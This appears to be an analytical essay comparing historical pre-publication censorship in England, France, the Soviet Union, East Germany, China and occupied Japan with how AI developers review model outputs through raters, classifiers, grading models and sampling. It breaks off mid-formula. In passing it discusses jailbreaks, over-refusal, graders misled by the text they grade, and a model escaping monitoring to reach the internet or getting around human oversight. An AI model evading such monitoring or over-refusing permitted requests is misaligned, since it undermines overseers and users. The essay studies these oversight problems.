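# What State Censorship Offices Show About Reviewing AI Outputs at Scale

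## How states reviewed texts before publication, and how AI outputs are reviewed today

In pre-publication review, an official must read and approve a work before it can be published. European governments introduced this kind of review within decades of the arrival of printing. They usually combined it with licensing, a legal requirement that a work or its printer have official permission. Some censorship offices lasted for generations and kept their readers' reports, registers of permissions, letters from authors and index cards. Historians have used these files to reconstruct who read the works, how they did it from day to day, and what they missed.

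Companies that build AI models now use a similar procedure, output review, which checks what a model produces before or after it reaches a user. The volume is far larger than any censorship office faced, and programs do most of the reading. Below, a reviewer is anyone or anything that judges an output, whether a state censor, a platform moderator or a program. A producer is anyone or anything that makes an output, whether an author, a publisher, a platform user or an AI model.

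### Five systems of state review

The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* made it illegal to print a book or pamphlet in England until a licenser had approved it. The act assigned licensers by subject. The lord chancellor or the chief judges took law books, a secretary of state took history and affairs of state, and the Earl Marshal took heraldry. Nearly everything else, including medicine and philosophy, went to the archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London. All of these officials could appoint deputies. The licenser read a handwritten copy, including the preface and dedication, and signed a statement that it contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church of England, the state or good manners. The printer had to put that statement and the licenser's name at the front of the book. For books in English, the licenser could demand and keep a second copy so that nobody could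 alter the text unnoticed after approval. The act also limited the number of master printers to twenty, not counting those of the king and the universities. It allowed royal messengers, or officers of the printers' and booksellers' guild with a constable, to enter houses, ask to see a licence and seize books.

The Licensing Act 1662 was in force from 1662 to 1679 and again from 1685 to 1695 (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*). From August 1663 Roger L'Estrange, the Surveyor of the Press, licensed the texts that other licensers did not cover and led the search for illegal printing. He distrusted the Stationers' Company, the guild that was supposed to help him. *'Very Knaves Besides'* (Reutcke, 2020) examines the motives of the company, L'Estrange and the bishop of London as enforcers. When the House of Commons let the law lapse, its members argued that it "in no wise answered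 the end for which it was made". Deazley shows that most of their other complaints concerned the guild's monopoly and the damage to trade, and that they hardly mentioned free speech.

In eighteenth-century France, royal censors read manuscripts for the Direction de la Librairie, the chancellor's office for the book trade. Darnton (2016), in *Censores em ação*, the Portuguese edition of *Censors at Work*, describes them as writers, professors, physicians and lawyers who censored on the side, most of them unpaid. A censor could approve a work, refuse it, ask for changes, or propose one of several grades of permission, from a full royal privilege down to an unofficial promise not to prosecute. Because a privilege carried the king's endorsement, censors judged quality as well as orthodoxy. One rejected a mathematics manual because it did not work through its problems in enough detail.

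In France, authorities could still suppress a book after it had received royal approval. *Royal Censorship of Books in Eighteenth-Century France*, by the historian Raymond Birn, presents approval as an attempt to protect authors and publishers from later condemnation. Bishops could denounce a printed book, and the Parlements, the high courts, could order the hangman to burn it. According to Cerf (1967), in *La Censure Royale à la fin du dix-huitième siècle*, Helvétius's philosophical treatise *De l'esprit* went on sale with a royal privilege on 27 July 1758. The king's council stopped the sale two weeks later, and the Parlement of Paris condemned the book to be burned the following February.

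The Soviet government founded Glavlit, its main censorship agency, in 1922. Glavlit's censors read almost everything before it was printed, including newspapers, posters and novels, and later reviewed broadcast scripts too. Printers needed their authorization for every edition. The censors could strike out passages, hold back an issue or ban a work, and the agency also ordered shops and libraries to remove books already in circulation. Much of the censors' daily reading involved checking texts against a secret list of facts that could not be published. The Communist Party's leadership could overrule the agency. A press law of 1990 abolished the system.

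East Germany required every book to have a *Druckgenehmigung*, a printed authorization slip, before it went to press, although the country's constitution ruled out censorship. In June 1990, some months after the regime collapsed, Robert Darnton visited the East Berlin office that had issued the slips and interviewed two of its staff, Christina Horn and Hans-Jürgen Wesener, for an article in The New York Review of Books. They described three stages. Publishers first negotiated with the office over books that had been submitted or might be commissioned. The office then entered the surviving projects in a yearly plan, which the Central Committee of the Communist party approved or changed. Finally, a censor went through the finished text line by line, with reports from the publisher and an outside reader on file.

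The party or the state owned every printing plant, so the censors could stop a book by withholding the slip. In current East German fiction, they stopped about half a dozen manuscripts a year and approved 200 to 250. These figures come from two people who had some reason to make their work sound mild. Even if the low figure is accurate, it is a poor measure of how strict the system was, because by their account writers and editors had done most of the cutting before a manuscript arrived.

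On Chinese internet platforms, the reviewers work for private companies. Batke and Edelson, in *Service-Level Censorship*, describe how the state demands removals, formally or informally, and threatens real consequences for companies that do not comply. A company can be liable for illegal content even if it had no way of knowing in advance that it was illegal. This is intermediary censorship, in which a publisher, editor or platform removes other people's work to avoid trouble with the authorities. Batke and Edelson distinguish it from content moderation, where a company enforces its own rules, such as a ban on advertising rival platforms. Software compares posts, images and livestreams with lists that each company largely compiles for itself, then deletes matches or passes them to a human. The company can remove a post, hide it from everyone except the person who wrote it, or report that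 person to the authorities. Platform reviewers work at the moment of posting or afterwards, whereas a licenser in London or a censor in Paris had a manuscript for days or weeks before anyone else saw it. Of the five systems, platform review is the closest to AI output review.

### A French manuscript from request to bookshop

In 1751 the chevalier de Mouhy, a hack novelist and occasional police spy, collected some essays under the title *Tablettes dramatiques* and sought a royal privilege to print them. Darnton reconstructed how the book moved through the censorship office.

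Mouhy first got permission to dedicate the book to the duke of Chartres, and a marshal of France wrote on his behalf to the father-in-law of Malesherbes. As director of the book trade, Malesherbes then had to appoint a censor to read the manuscript. The usual rule, which Cerf quotes from Malesherbes's memoranda, was to give each author a censor who wrote in the same field. The censors were divided into six subject groups, from theology to geography and the fine arts. Malesherbes gave Mouhy's manuscript to Moncrif, a playwright and member of the Académie française, and let him know that the marshal took an interest in the case.

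In later decades a clerk named Lemercier sorted submissions by the titles on the request forms, which could mislead him. Guettard, a geologist who censored scientific works, once received a manuscript titled as a defence of France's poor soils, but its second part was a fierce attack on financiers and the clergy. He advised that only the first part could be printed. He thought the author had written that part to get the second past an inattentive reader.

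The manuscript given to the censor Moncrif was badly handwritten, and he took a long time to read it. Like every censor, he had to initial each page he approved. The initials let the director verify that the censor had read what he passed, and they guarded against later changes to the text. Mouhy was in a hurry and persuaded Moncrif to release a first batch of initialled pages, so that the book could be registered at Malesherbes's next audience and the printer could start. Moncrif would read the rest in the meantime and later compare the proofs with the initialled pages.

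The censor also owed the director a report. Rules reprinted in an official almanac in 1781 required him to head it with the number of his assignment, describe the work briefly, and either state that nothing prevented its printing or give his reasons for refusing. A refused manuscript went back without initials. Most of the reports Cerf read fill two pages of close handwriting, and one runs to more than twenty. Birn's *Royal Book Censorship on the Eve of Revolution (May-December 1788)* describes a late example, in which the censor Cadet de Saineville reviewed a book by Charles-François Bouche, a lawyer who wanted the nobles and clergy of Provence to pay tax on their land. He outlined all seven chapters, toned down some sentences, cut several passages on feudal property, and warned that the powerful people the book attacked might take it as a war cry. He recommended a guarded form of approval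 and left the decision to the keeper of the seals, the minister above him, who agreed. The book was on sale by late spring.

Once the office had granted permission, its clerks and then the booksellers' guild registered the work, and printing could begin. The censor then had to compare the printed book with the manuscript, which the administration kept for this purpose. In Mouhy's case the proofs never came. Moncrif instead received a finished copy, along with the manuscript the printers had used, and found many passages in the book that he had never approved. Some remarks on page 76 were certain to offend his colleagues at the Académie. He went round the bookshops that had the first copies, tore out the page, and made Mouhy replace it before the rest of the edition went on sale.

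In this case, every safeguard in the procedure worked as designed except the comparison of proofs, which the author could skip. Moncrif recovered because few copies had left the printer. Cerf, who studied the years from 1769 to 1788, judged the censors conscientious and the filter an excellent instrument, at least in its parts, but criticized the vague direction from above. She based this judgment on 359 surviving reports, which she did not offer as a representative sample, from a period in which the registers list nearly 17,000 works. The reports are also letters to a superior, and even a careless censor would have assured the director that he had read and initialled every page.

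### How developers review AI outputs

A chatbot writes a new text for every request while the user waits, so a reviewer can't hold the text for two weeks as a censor could hold a manuscript. Developers have therefore spread the review over several stages, some of them long before the output exists. In *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, Gahntz (2023) distinguished controls built into a model from filters added to it, rules of use for customers, and hosting sites' decisions about whether to offer a model. There are more layers now, but the same division still applies.

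During training, human raters compare two or more candidate answers to a request and mark the best one, following written guidelines. The developer collects many comparisons and trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means a chance of about 88 percent. The developer then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. Raters never see the outputs that customers later receive. Their choices affect those outputs through the reward model, which is a statistical summary of those choices, including the mistakes.

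Developers use the same training methods for the narrower purpose of teaching a model to refuse. They train it on forbidden requests paired with polite refusals, and on harmless requests that look similar, paired with full answers. The trained model is then very likely to decline forbidden requests. No separate person or system reads the output, because the check is part of how the model writes. The two typical failures are jailbreaks, where users find wordings that get a forbidden answer, and over-refusal, where the model declines requests that its rules allow.

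A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads the request, the answer or both during the conversation. It returns a score for each forbidden category, and if a score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer, replaces it, or sends the case elsewhere. This is the method most like the licenser's, since it checks a finished text before it reaches the reader, but the check sometimes comes too late. Batke and Edelson report that a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek sometimes gives an answer and deletes it seconds later, replacing it with a suggestion to change the subject. They also found that such live checks can depend on where the model runs. On a server in China, a separate mechanism screens inputs and outputs, while the same model on a foreign server has only the restraints it learned in training.

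Developers also use models to grade other models. The grader receives an output and written criteria, and returns a mark or a verdict, sometimes with reasons. It can replace human raters during training, run through large sets of test questions before a release, or monitor an agent, a model that takes actions such as running commands or filling in web forms. Grading an agent often means judging actions, and stopping an action late can be worse than stopping a sentence late. A grading model can apply criteria that no keyword list could express. But the text it grades can mislead it, and it may miss the same problems as the model under review, especially if the same company trained both on similar data.

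The last layer is sampling outputs after users have received them. The developer stores some conversations, selects some at random or because a classifier marked them as doubtful, and has people or models read them. This review comes too late to stop those outputs, but it can lead to a suspended account, a revised rule or new training examples. According to Batke and Edelson, the Chinese software company Qihoo 360 combines live screening with human reviewers who read chats and update the model's blocklist. Random sampling is the only one of these methods that finds failures no other layer flagged.

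### Misses and false alarms

Any reviewer can make two kinds of error. A miss is a forbidden or harmful output that the reviewer lets through, and a false alarm is an acceptable output that the reviewer flags or blocks. Lowering a classifier's threshold for flagging reduces misses but increases false alarms.

When harmful outputs are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly acceptable ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It stops 950 harmful outputs and misses 50, but it also flags 9,990 acceptable ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven is right. If people must check every flag, they will spend most of their time on acceptable outputs. Crude rules make the problem worse. Gahntz reported that the image generator Midjourney,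 trying to prevent sexual pictures, for a time refused any request containing certain words for the reproductive system, including "cervix".

French royal censors faced a similar trade-off, according to Cerf's analysis. If they were too lax, the Church and the Parlements would attack the books they had approved, but excessive strictness drove authors to clandestine printers and foreign presses, where no royal censor would see their work. A developer whose model refuses too much has a comparable problem, since users can switch to a competitor's model or to one they can download and run without any filter.

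Both terms depend on whose rule is applied. The rules that state censors enforced were usually the wrong ones, and most of what the censors suppressed was legitimate speech. In April 1788 a royal censor rejected a new edition of Condorcet's essay against slavery. It appeared only because the office, embarrassed at refusing Condorcet, the secretary of the Academy of Sciences, asked a second censor, who recommended toleration. Birn found both verdicts in the files. Horn, the East German censor, never let through statistics on the state of the environment. In mid-2023 official cremation figures disappeared from Chinese government sites and social media after they had contradicted the official death toll from COVID-19. The authorities considered each of these texts dangerous and would have counted passing one as a miss, but the public would have benefited.

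Calling a censorship office effective means only that it did what the state wanted. Output review is partly different because some of its targets, such as instructions for making weapons, have few defenders, and catching them may well be a public good. But a classifier blocks whatever its owner trained it to block, and the live screening that could stop a recipe for nerve gas also stops an answer about the Tiananmen massacre.

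### The roles side by side

Each of these systems has an authority that sets the rules, a reviewer, a producer and a reader, but they differ in who fills these roles.

| System | Authority | Reviewer | Producer | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1662–1695 | Crown and Parliament | Judges, ministers, bishops and their deputies; L'Estrange | Authors and printers | Buyers of print |
| France, eighteenth century | The king, through the chancellor | Royal censors | Authors and booksellers | Buyers of print |
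| Soviet Union | Communist Party leadership | Glavlit's censors | Authors, editors, broadcasters | The Soviet public |
| East Germany | Central Committee of the party | Book-trade office of the Ministry of Culture | Authors and publishers | The East German public |
| Chinese platforms | The party-state | Company staff and software | Platform users | Other users |
| AI output review | Mainly the developer, within the law | Raters, classifiers, grading models | The AI model | The user, or a program that acts on the output |

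Readers did not always know that a censor had intervened. In England, the licence was printed at the front of the book. Timothy Garton Ash recounts in The New York Review of Books that the East German novelist Christa Wolf was famous enough to insist on marking the cuts in her novel *Kassandra* with bracketed dots in seven places, and that readers looked for the missing words in the West German edition. Chinese platforms, by contrast, have moved towards hiding posts without telling the people who wrote them. Chatbot users can easily see a refusal, but they cannot easily tell when training has made an answer vaguer.

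Four differences could break the comparison, and each needs testing against the evidence.

Marie-Madeleine Bonafon, a princess's chambermaid, spent thirteen and a half years confined to the Bastille and a convent for writing a fairy tale about the king's love life, and her punishment could deter other authors from writing similar things. A model declines because training has raised the probability of declining, not because it fears punishment. However, the people who choose the training examples may well fear regulators, lawsuits or the press, and some of their caution could reach the model through those examples.

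A classifier can read every output a company's models produce, whereas Moncrif had to work through a badly handwritten manuscript page by page. Machine reading therefore removes reading time as a bottleneck. Judgment still takes work, and the number of false alarms suggests that the burden may simply move to whoever has to decide the flagged cases.

An AI developer normally controls both the model that produces the outputs and the reviewer that checks them. Such overlap was unusual in French censorship, though a censor named Secousse once approved an anthology of legal texts that he had edited himself. A developer that finds a bad output can change the model that wrote it, which no censor could do to an author. The developer also sells the outputs, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a reviewer that rarely interrupts.

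If a French censor refused a text, its author could ask for another censor, and Condorcet's essay survived because its second reader disagreed with the first. Copies of the same classifier share its errors, because they return the same score when given the same text and settings. Another copy therefore can't correct a wrongful block, and a wording that gets past one copy gets past them all. This uniformity has the advantage that a text's fate doesn't depend on which copy reviews it, but it also means that more copies add capacity without providing a second opinion.

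## Choosing what to review, when, and who does it

An authority that reviews other people's texts has to decide how much to cover, whether to check before or after release, and whether to use its own officials or make the industry police itself. These decisions depend on one another. Reading everything in advance takes many readers, so states have handed part of the work to printers, publishers and platforms, whose interests differ from theirs.

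### England's universal rule and its selective use

Under the act of 1662, printing a text without a license was illegal, even if the text was harmless. Yet the historian Michael Treadwell, in *The Stationers and the Printing Acts at the End of the Seventeenth Century* (2002), found no charges against texts that were unlicensed but not also seditious. In practice, officials used the rule against texts they already objected to.

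It suited that purpose well. To show that a pamphlet was seditious, a prosecutor had to argue about what it meant, whereas an officer could see from the front of a book that it had no licence, and that was reason enough to seize it. The absence of charges over harmless books suggests that printers could safely ignore the rule for them. If they often did, officers also had many offenders to choose from. The act left them further room in the penalties, since it provided for fines, imprisonment and the destruction of presses but, as Reutcke notes, did not specify them any further.

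Reutcke studied London's illegal trade in Catholic books and suggests that its printers and booksellers at times enjoyed informal toleration, which helped their books escape detection. The enforcers used the act for their own ends, and full enforcement may never have been the goal. On this view, Parliament kept renewing the act because it was flexible. The books of one religious minority are a narrow basis for judging the whole law, but the argument fits Treadwell's finding. It also affects how to read the court records, because prosecutions under such a law reflect the officers' priorities more than the printers' obedience.

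On 11 February 1695, the day the Commons refused to renew the act, they appointed a committee to draft a replacement. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)*, describes a narrower bill that kept review before publication only for books on divinity, law, affairs of state and the history of the realm. Science, philosophy and art would have been exempt. In exchange, every work would have had to carry the printer's name and the place of printing, and anyone who put their name to a work would have been liable for it as if they had written it. The philosopher John Locke had earlier proposed a similar liability rule as the only restraint printing needed. The bill never left committee, mainly because it did not protect the booksellers' property in their titles.

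### The Stationers' bargain

That property was half of a long-standing bargain between the Crown and the Stationers' Company. Deazley calls the arrangement mutually beneficial. The Crown needed people who knew the presses, the typefaces and the men who owned them, and the company had them. It helped the government watch the press and find and suppress illegal printing. In return, the law supported the company's control of the trade, including a register in which members entered the titles they claimed the right to print.

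The arrangement worked best when the government's and the company's interests coincided. If a printer with a secret press offended the government and also undercut a guild member, the company had its own reason to act. It had less reason to pursue a profitable illegal book that one of its members was selling. The public paid for the policing through the company's monopoly. Locke complained that the company controlled the ancient Latin authors and sold badly printed editions at excessive prices.

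Four days after the Commons ordered the replacement bill, the master of the company called an extraordinary meeting. The members agreed to petition against the bill and authorized the treasurer to pay whatever that cost. The petitioners warned that without protection for their property they would be "utterly ruined". The royal court and the bishops also objected that the bill failed to secure property, but two of its supporters told Locke that each party meant something different by the word. The bishops, they wrote, "think property a very popular word, which Licensor is not." The court wanted to keep granting patents, and the company wanted ownership to depend on its register.

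After the lapse, officials could still punish people for a text once it was in print. In May 1695 the Lords Justices declared that seditious libel remained a crime at common law, and the secretaries of state began issuing warrants for the arrest of suspects. But they acted rarely, mostly when Parliament pressed them or when criticism was especially hostile or persistent. There were soon more newspapers than Robert Stephens, the official messenger of the press, could follow. Over ten years members of Parliament tried twelve times to bring back some regulation by statute and succeeded only once, with a measure against blasphemy. Relying on punishment after publication ended the wait for a licence, but it required somebody to notice the offending text, and the state had given up its arrangement with the guild that used to look for such texts.

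### Three grades of permission in France

French officials also had limited control, and they dealt with it by varying how openly they approved a book. Cerf describes three grades of approval in the censors' reports.

The privilege was the original form. It carried the great seal and, like an entry in the Stationers' register, protected the bookseller's property. A book with a privilege also contained a short printed approval with the censor's name, which made him answerable to the public. After the scandal over *De l'esprit*, its censor, Tercier, lost his place as a censor and his senior post at the foreign ministry. Censors therefore kept the privilege for orthodox books that could not embarrass anyone.

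The tacit permission, in use from 1715, had no seal, and readers did not see the censor's name. It had no basis in law, but the office kept a register of requests for it. Censors often proposed it for books they would not give a privilege. When the author of a book on the American revolution wanted a privilege, the censor reported that this was out of the question and that even a tacit permission might be too much.

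The lowest grade, the simple tolerance, was not recorded in the official registers. Malesherbes explained that a bookseller was told he could print secretly and the police would pretend not to know. Because nobody could predict how angry the clergy and the courts would be, the bookseller had to be ready to make the whole edition disappear as soon as he was warned. The promise came from the head of the Paris police, since only he could keep searchers away. Malesherbes admitted that some booksellers had got into trouble by relying on a tolerance they had only assumed.

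Officials accepted these irregular arrangements because strict review sent books abroad. In 1773 the mathematician d'Alembert wrote to the king of Prussia about authors who would have cut half of what they wanted to say to avoid trouble. When the censors demanded the rest as well, these authors cut nothing and sent their manuscripts to Marc-Michel Rey in Amsterdam or to Gabriel Cramer, Voltaire's printer. Unlicensed pedlars then sold the books in France. The tacit permission began as a way to recover some of this trade. Booksellers submitted books that were already in print and that came from abroad or were falsely presented as foreign, because legal sale would bring in more buyers. Malesherbes deliberately widened the use of tacit permission because he thought the trade had grown too large, and the public too eager, for strict censorship to work.

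Tacit permissions, the middle grade, became more formal over time. By the last quarter of the century the booksellers' guild was issuing extracts of them to its members. One censor, Bruys des Gardes, hesitated to grant one to a book on the land tax that attacked former ministers by name. Tacit permissions had become almost as legal as sealed ones, and he did not want to vouch for the book. Because each record that protected the bookseller also increased the risk to the official, censors in his position turned to the less formal simple tolerance. Graded permission brought more books under the censors' review, but the most doubtful books ended up in the grade with the least documentation.

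### Weibo between the state and its users

The Chinese authorities have given platforms a task like the Stationers' but no monopoly in return. The authorities can fine, suspend or close companies that fail, according to China Books Review's *Censors Life* (2026). Fanfou, the country's first microblogging service, went offline for 16 months in 2009 and 2010 after its users posted about riots in Urumqi. A company that removes too much can also lose users, who want lively conversation and can go to a rival for it.

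*The business of censorship* (2016), by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), shows how managers at Sina Weibo weighed the two risks. A former employee of its censorship department gave CPJ several hundred pages of daily orders from 2011 to 2014. The parent company would not confirm that they were genuine. In January 2013, users were protesting online because a propaganda official had allegedly rewritten the new year editorial of *Southern Weekly*, a newspaper in Guangdong. On 4 January, managers told staff not to be stricter than Tencent, Weibo's main competitor. Three days later, they ordered staff to block sharing of most posts and hide only the extreme ones, adding, "Do not overkill." When a news item was less sensitive, they chose the mildest measure that would work, much as a French censor might choose a tacit permission over a refusal.

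Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, annotated leaked documents from Sina Weibo and found that the company had disobeyed 16 percent of the government's directives, mainly because it was concerned about censoring more strictly than Tencent. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to an agent who knows more about the work and wants something different. Divided government made the problem worse, because a company that takes orders from many agencies has more room to choose among them. The former employee told CPJ that even the Ministry of Agriculture could order posts removed.

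Sina still obeyed about five in six directives. The figure comes from one company in a market with one strong rival, so it is weak evidence of how often other platforms disobey. But it is a rare direct measurement of disobedience, which historians of the Stationers can only infer from lawsuits and letters.

The company's own staff were another weak point. Made in China Journal's *Me and My Censor* recounts that for four months in 2013, a Weibo censor named Liu Lipeng let three or four thousand posts build up in his queue and then released them all with one click. A count of the directives the company disobeyed would not include that. The state has since looked for ways to check on its agents. Batke and Edelson report that in 2020 China's internet regulator hired a research institute to build a system that would plant illegal posts on commercial platforms and record how the platforms responded.

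### Occupied Japan's move to review after publication

Most of these systems differ in so many ways that the effect of timing is hard to isolate. The American-led occupation of Japan offers a closer comparison because one agency, the Civil Censorship Detachment, reviewed the press before publication at first and after publication later. The agency began work in September 1945, and its staff grew from under 1,000 to a peak of 8,700 in 1947, according to Yamamoto's study of its Japanese employees, *CCD雇用の日本人検閲者の労働現場*. That peak figure includes the people who opened mail and monitored telegrams and telephone calls.

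At first, publishers had to submit proofs and wait. MITH's *Media Control*, a history from the University of Maryland, notes that newspapers sometimes lost time on breaking news or missed an exclusive. From late 1947 until November 1949, the censors read most publications only after they appeared. Editors who broke the rules received a letter of disapproval or, in the worst cases, a visit or a fine. Publications on the far left and far right still had to submit proofs.

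The change was less abrupt than the dates suggest, because regional newspapers had been reviewed after publication almost from the start. The Hiroshima daily Chugoku Shimbun has described how such papers sent two copies of each printed issue to a branch of the detachment. Nakane's *GHQ の事後検閲* examined more than 300 issues of magazines of tanka, a short poem form, and found that some were reviewed after publication even in the earlier period. In both periods, review after publication looked looser than review before publication.

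*GHQ press code, imposed 78 years ago today, strictly controlled speech* (Yabui, 2023) reports that censors examined at least 74,126 of the Hiroshima paper's 97,225 surviving articles from 1946 to 1949 and found 94 in violation, or about one in 790. One violation was shortening General MacArthur's name in a report that Hiroshima's mayor had asked him for permission to seek aid from overseas. Most of the 1947 issues are missing, so the true number of violations is probably higher. MITH estimates that perhaps 98 percent of the material in the main archive, which covers the whole country, passed. Editors who knew the rules may have left out what they expected the censors to reject, so neither figure shows that the reading was pointless.

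Under late review, censors could not stop an article from reaching subscribers, and a letter to the editor could influence only the next issue. In the early phase, by the newspaper's own count, 71 of its articles on the atomic bombing slipped through. Officials accepted this for policy reasons. In *Japan's Free Press* (2007), an account the US Army posted decades later, Major Daniel Imboden, a press officer of the occupation and hardly a neutral witness, presented the change as a sign of trust in editors who had learned to act responsibly. MITH places it in a wider review of American policy in 1947 and 1948, when officials came to see strict censorship as an obstacle to the free press they said they wanted.

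### When to review an AI model and its outputs

Developers can approve a model before release, screen each output as the model writes it, or sample outputs afterwards. Approving a model resembles the part of the 1662 act that limited who could run a printing house, because both are judgments about a producer, made before its texts exist. Parliament also required a licence for each book because it did not think approving the printers was enough.

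Testing before release also has a statistical limit, which applies equally to sampling later. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 outputs. The chance that a random sample of n outputs includes at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n. That is about 10 percent for 10,000 outputs, and the developer would have to check about 300,000 to reach 95 percent. If the model produces a million outputs a day, about ten of them will be dangerous. Testers can improve the odds of finding such answers by writing requests that are likely to cause trouble, but the public will send requests that the testers didn't think of.

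Screening every output avoids the sampling problem but produces false alarms, as any filter does. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm an output does before anyone can respond. The occupation authorities could accept writing to an editor after publication because most violations did them little damage. Responding late is no use when a model has already given someone instructions for a weapon or an agent has deleted a company's files. After 1947, the occupation reviewed a few Japanese publications in advance and the rest after publication. This suggests a sensible division for AI, with live screening for severe and irreversible harms and sampling for the others. However, the occupation chose which publications to review in advance by the publisher's politics, which are a poor guide to what any particular article will contain.

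Selective enforcement can also occur when AI outputs are reviewed. A classifier applies the same threshold to every output, so it can't make an exception for a friend as a censorship officer could, but staff still decide which flagged accounts to suspend. If the developer's terms of use forbid far more than staff ever act on, most users are breaking some rule and the company can choose whom to exclude. The English record suggests checking for this by comparing cases where the company acted with similar cases where it did nothing, because a count of suspended accounts would not reveal it.

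OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to customers, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, the most advanced models train without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. A central system can also cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. No censorship office needed similar controls, because a manuscript does nothing while it waits for review, but a model that can run commands may cause harm before anyone has decided whether to release it.

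The review before staff use also closes a gap in the assessment of internal models. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, applied its assessment of the gravest risks to models released outside the company. It covered internal models only in some cases, where the risk was that a model might get around human oversight. If public release requires a demanding review and internal use does not, a developer has an incentive to keep a powerful model inside the company and use it there for longer, just as strict French censors gave authors an incentive to print in Amsterdam. Internal use could then become widespread and poorly documented, as simple tolerance was in France.

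### Developers as their own reviewers

The developer judges its own product at each of these points. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The company promises not to release a model with a high level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but its own management decides what is sufficient.

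A company that reviews its own products can reach an inconvenient conclusion. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never given a model this rating before, and the rating committed the company to stronger safeguards. However, the rating also advertises what the model can do. A better test of self-review would be a decision that cost the company sales without making its product look more capable.

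The Stationers and Sina both enforced the rules more willingly where enforcement also served their business. By the same logic, we can expect a developer to be diligent about outputs that would embarrass it or lead to a lawsuit, and less diligent where strict review annoys paying users and the harm falls on strangers. Competition matters even when every company faces the same law. Miller found that Sina worried about being stricter than Tencent, although both were subject to the same state. A common rule for AI developers would therefore not remove the pressure to be lenient unless each company could also see that its rivals were applying it.

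A developer's self-review is harder to check than Sina's in one respect. Miller could compare the state's orders with the company's response because the orders came from outside. A developer that finds a voluntary rule inconvenient can change it, and an auditor who compares the developer's decisions with the new version will find no breach. Keeping dated copies of every version, with reasons for each change, would partly solve this problem.

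OpenAI has also begun to shift the burden of argument to developers, whereas a French censor who refused a book had to explain why. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that such rigour is difficult for AI, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complications. With a safety case, missing evidence counts against the model, but the case is useful only if its reader is willing to reject it.

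Outsiders now do some of that reading. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure site inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This adds a second opinion from people whose income does not depend on selling the model. Their position is still weaker than that of the Parlement of Paris, because they need OpenAI's permission to work there, while the Parlement could condemn a book without the royal censor's invitation.

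## Writing the rules and assigning blame for mistakes

In 1759, the year the Parlement of Paris condemned *De l'esprit*, Malesherbes wrote a memorandum with two principles for managing censors. The office should give them only fixed and certain rules, and they should answer only to the person who appointed them. According to Cerf, the office neglected both principles after Malesherbes left in 1763. The reports she read record how conscientious reviewers behaved when the rules were vague and several powerful bodies could punish them.

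### Vague rules and opposite rulings

The basic rule was that a book must contain nothing against religion, the government or good morals. Some censors referred only to "the limits of censorship", without defining them. Censors in doubt could get help from Malesherbes, who annotated reports, rewrote some himself and helped choose individual corrections. His successors left few notes, some as short as "let pass" or "stop".

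Without guidance, censors relied on their own opinions. In 1775 Cadet de Saineville read a plan by Mercier de la Rivière for free public schools with a civic catechism. He noted that religion played no part in it, predicted that a society run on its principles would come as close as possible to happiness, and gladly granted a tacit permission. In 1786 another censor, the church lawyer Camus, read a school textbook that taught morals from reason alone and left religion to other teachers. Camus thought the author's intentions were excellent, but he refused a tacit permission because he thought teaching children such a morality destroyed Christianity rather than just setting it aside.

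These rulings were eleven years apart, and reforming economists were in favour at court in 1775. Camus also cited the readers' age as a reason for special care. The two verdicts on Condorcet's essay against slavery are better evidence of inconsistency because they concerned the same book and came about two months apart, although Birn notes that Condorcet softened some passages for the second censor.

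The censors knew they lacked direction. Cadet de Saineville kept one manuscript on taxes and the grain trade for about seven months because the government had changed and he was unsure what it would now accept. In 1787 his colleague Artaud proposed that the office send every censor a short instruction on the principles then in favour.

Cerf found that censors working under vague rules generally became stricter. If the rules had merely confused them, some would have become too lenient and others too strict. She cites Cadet de Saineville, who wrote in 1787 that Malesherbes might have released a certain history of the king's council, but that several of his successors would have opposed it. Cerf did not calculate refusal rates, and she acknowledges that her reading conflicts with some of the conclusions the historian Furet drew from the registers of permissions. The evidence for this drift is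 therefore stronger for difficult books than for the office's whole output.

### What a mistake costs the reviewer

Tercier's dismissal over *De l'esprit* shows what a censor risked by approving a book. He had followed the ordinary procedure, but he lost even his post at the foreign ministry, which had nothing to do with books, after a senior prosecutor and the archbishop joined the attack on the book. Helvétius, who wrote it, lost his post at court. Cerf reports no comparable punishment for a censor who refused a harmless work.

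This imbalance can make severity rational. Let p be the chance, in the reviewer's judgment, that a work is forbidden. Let M be what a miss costs him personally, and R what a wrong refusal costs him. If he passes the work, his expected cost is pM. If he refuses it, his expected cost is (1 − p)R. Refusing is cheaper when pM > (1 − p)R, which rearranges to

p > R/(R + M).

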